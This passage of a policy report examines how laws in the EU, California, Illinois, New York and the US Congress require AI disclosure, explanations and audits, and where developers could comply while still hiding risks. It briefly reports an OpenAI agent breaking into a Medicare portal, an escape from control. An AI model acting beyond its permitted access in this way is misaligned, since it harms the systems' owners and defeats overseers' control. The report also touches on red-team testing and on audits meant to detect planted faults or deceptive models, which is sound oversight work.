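*Cooling-off periods* could bar evaluators from joining a company for, say, a year after assessing it, since an evaluator who hopes for a job there may avoid offending it. But many people with the right skills come from these companies and may want to return, so a long ban could discourage them from becoming evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between companies, which would limit loyalty to one client but waste some of what they had learned about its systems.

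*Legal protection for good-faith testers* would mainly help uninvited auditors. Someone who tries to make a public chatbot leak data may look like an attacker, and the company could close their account or sue. OpenAI had to switch off its automatic bans for UK AISI, but an academic without an agreement has no such arrangement. A law could protect testers who avoid harming users and report faults privately first. Attackers might claim to be testers, so the law would need clear rules about what testers may do and how quickly they must report a fault. It would not give testers access inside the company or protect employees who speak to evaluators there. For assessors working inside companies, Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Staff would need similar protection.

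## Which of the three does the law require, and what counts as compliance?

Several of these remedies would need new laws. Most laws that apply as of December 2026 require disclosure. The EU also gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Apart from New York City's bias audits, most audit requirements that legislators have passed take effect in 2027 or later.

### Duties to disclose

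The EU's AI Act (2024) requires different companies to disclose information to different readers. Article 13 covers high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must give instructions to the deployer (the organisation that uses it). If a software firm sold the bank its loan model, the instructions would have to state how accurate the model is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The bank might then learn that the model is right for only 60% of applicants under 25. The applicants probably wouldn't, because Article 13 doesn't require the provider to give them the instructions.

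Article 50 is meant to inform people who deal with AI directly. A chatbot's provider must make sure that users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect. These duties have little to do with finding faults, since a chatbot that tells users it is a machine can still leak customers' account details.

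Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, which are roughly what researchers call foundation models. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and give the European Commission's AI Office this documentation on request. Companies that build on the model get a shorter version. The public gets a summary of the training data, but no test results.

California requires more public information about risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new model summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion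 of damage, in a single incident. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Who must inform whom | What is enough | Who enforces it | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems inform deployers | Instructions covering accuracy, limits and known risks | National authorities | No |
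| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers inform users and audiences | A notice, label or machine-readable mark | National authorities and, for some systems, the AI Office | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models inform the AI Office, other developers and the public | Technical documentation and a public summary of training data | AI Office | Yes, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
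| California SB 53 | Large developers inform the public | A framework, and a report on each new model | State attorney general | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers inform the public | Much the same as in California | State attorney general | No, the main duties start on 1 January 2027 |

The EU postponed Article 13 and its other rules for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force in July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The law firm Cobalt notes that most of Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

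These laws also require developers to report some incidents to the authorities, but the definitions exclude a lot. Under California's law, a loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal doesn't appear to have injured anyone, so the break-in probably would not have counted under that category. A developer could therefore comply without reporting an escape that an outsider would want to know about.

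### The right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, such as a loan refusal. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can usually demand human review and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the organisation that controls their data. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system.

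The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her finances as too weak. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so the agency could not simply send her a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, known as a counterfactual explanation.

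If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. In the earlier example, the bank that published 50 million weights would not satisfy this ruling, while the bank that sent clear letters would come much closer, even though it kept no records that anyone could check them against.

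Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The court widened the article's scope in 2023 by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. But a bank whose staff really weigh each application may still fall outside the article.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers part of this gap. It lets people ask the deployer of a high-risk system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the system's output, even if a person makes the final choice, and the decision significantly affects the applicant in a way they consider harmful. It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right in December 2026. Article 86 is not in the chapter on high-risk systems that the EU postponed, so it appears to have applied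 since August. But that chapter contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and an applicant would have trouble relying on Article 86 without them.

### Duties to submit to an examination

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider can sell a high-risk system in the EU. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also build the system to log events automatically, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and keep technical documentation for ten years.

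For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself by checking its documentation and quality procedures, then signs a declaration that the system conforms. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, as well as many products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside assessment under older safety laws. National authorities can ask for the documents later. All of this is postponed along with Article 13. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role and extended the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which may help providers find faults they could not otherwise lawfully look for.

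For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on a voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to let qualified, independent evaluators test its models, in addition to its own testing. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, and when the developer searches for suitable evaluators but can't find any. The AI Office accepts adherence to the code as a way to show compliance with the AI Act, while developers that don't sign have to show it by other means. The code has been available since 2025, and the AI Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

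Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Companies with revenue above $500 million will have to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit is meant to check whether the developer complies with its own safety framework, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the software supplier Carahsoft. If federal rules come to require equivalent audits, a developer may be able to meet the Illinois duty by complying with those rules (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

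California has passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It explicitly does not require developers to engage one. But in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of that system to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives developers some reason to volunteer. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have had a state commission publish minimum standards for legal compliance and more advanced ones for safety. The final law does not make that distinction.

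The other Californian law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which nobody outside the register may sell audits of compliance with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final version bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

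| Measure | Who examines what | Compulsory? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act conformity assessment | Usually the provider, against the Act's requirements | Yes | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators test the most capable models, with exceptions | Only for developers that sign | In use |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor hired by the developer, against the developer's framework | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
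| California SB 813 | Designated verifiers assess risks | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, criteria due a year later |
| California AB 1405 | The state registers auditors | For auditors | Register due by 1 January 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act | An auditor checks compliance, and a licensed verifier judges adequacy | Would be | Not law |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls | No | Signed in September 2026 |

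### A bill that separates compliance from adequacy

An auditor may confirm that a developer followed its framework without assessing whether the framework was adequate. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly compliance audit for developers that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Those that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also need a licensed verifier to assess, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were adequate.

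The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. This is a test of safety, unlike a comparison with the developer's own promises, but it is very hard to apply. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about how much a faster cure for a disease is worth. A verifier could also, in principle, approve a dangerous model because it expected enormous benefits.

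Verifiers would have a right to unredacted records, systems and staff. They would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored it. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct. In the earlier calculation about softened reports, the loss of a licence increases the penalty for getting caught, while immunity reduces it.

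The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control over a frontier model, even if no one is injured. It might have covered the Medicare breach, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the breach once it knew enough to believe it had happened. But the report would have gone confidentially to the Commerce Department, and the Australian government might have waited just as long to find out.

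According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the adequacy assessments but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

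The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, deals with some of the same matters but has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight: controls within each company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that makes sure problems are fixed. The accord does not name a common auditor or set a testing method, so a company could hire a different firm from its rivals, give it less access and still comply. According to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

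### How a developer can comply and still be unsafe

Suppose one developer's framework forbids it to release any model that helps amateurs make biological weapons, while another developer's framework promises only that managers will "carefully consider" what to do about such a model. Each developer finds that its newest model helps amateurs in this way and releases it anyway. The first has broken California's law, but the second probably hasn't. An Illinois auditor who compared each company's conduct with its own framework would report a breach only by the first company, because it made the stronger promise.

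Laws of this kind therefore give developers a reason to promise less. Publication partly offsets this, because critics can point out which frameworks are vaguer. The fines are a weak deterrent, since a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to California's main duties.

A company can comply with a requirement to explain its decisions by disclosing something true but minor. Suppose the bank's model marks an applicant down heavily for her postcode, and the bank writes that it would have approved the loan if she had owed £1,000 less. This is true, and a court might well find the letter clear and sufficient. But the letter doesn't mention the postcode penalty, without which she would have got the loan even with her existing debts.

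Under the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must explain the principles it actually applied, so a letter that conceals the main one arguably breaks the law. But the applicant has no reason to suspect the omission, and a judge can't test whether the letter is faithful unless someone examines the model.

In a conformity assessment, somebody does examine the model, but it may be the company that built it. If the bank developed its own loan model, it would decide whether its training data represented young borrowers well enough and whether the model was accurate enough. It could honestly conclude that 94% accuracy overall was good enough without ever calculating the figure for applicants under 25. The declaration still has some value, because the bank risks a fine if the system doesn't meet the requirements, and a later investigator can start from the bank's documentation. But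 customers who see the EU's conformity mark may mistake the declaration for an independent judgement.

### Disclosure first, compulsory audits, or neither?

Supporters of starting with disclosure can point out that it requires relatively little extra work. Large developers already write system cards, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a system card can serve as the report required by the Illinois act. Lawmakers can require disclosure without agreeing on what a safe model is or waiting for enough qualified auditors. Once several developers have published their frameworks, regulators can compare them and see what a reasonable minimum might be. If a developer lies, prosecutors have a written statement to use against it.

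The same reasoning applies to governments. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump in a September letter to publish the framework under which federal agencies review frontier models. Outsiders cannot judge whether a review is strict if its criteria are secret.

Evidence on published reports suggests that readers rarely notice what a developer has left out, which is the main argument for compulsory audits. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois act as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work. According to a California Legislature analysis, the office of AB 1405's author compares such audits to those that reduce risk in financial markets. A law can also compel access. Anthropic was free to decline UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, whereas a developer covered by the FRONTIER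 Act would have to open its records to a verifier.

Opponents of both kinds of duty think it is too early to impose either. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports Trump's view that AI companies should police themselves. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as a patchwork, which can force a company to satisfy several regulators. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that an early draft of the federal legislation would have restricted state laws for three years. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the auditors' register would cost the public $5 million to $10 million a year.

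The best argument for waiting is probably that the methods aren't ready. In AuditBench, even the best tool found only 58% of planted faults, so a law requiring such audits today could produce many clean reports that mean little. It might also lock in techniques that researchers are about to replace. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, also worries about fixed rules, but rather than wait, it wants the government to set the goal, license competing verifiers and let them improve their methods. It also thinks the FRONTIER Act should give officials more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, before a catastrophe is imminent.

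Immature methods are a good reason for caution about adequacy assessments, but a weak reason to oppose disclosure. Developers released several major models in 2026 while California's law was in force, so the duty to publish evidently didn't stop them. An auditor can also check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing how to detect a deceptive model. Compliance audits seem feasible now, provided the law sets minimum contents for the framework. Otherwise, companies with the vaguest frameworks will pass most easily. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to write these minimum requirements within 180 days.

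Compulsory audits can still be dishonest, as Gujarat's old system showed. Under both the Illinois act and the federal FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own auditor. The FRONTIER Act would ban payments that depend on the result and let the Commerce Department order a new assessment to check the auditor's findings. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but those were routine, while the department would decide whether and when to order a new assessment.
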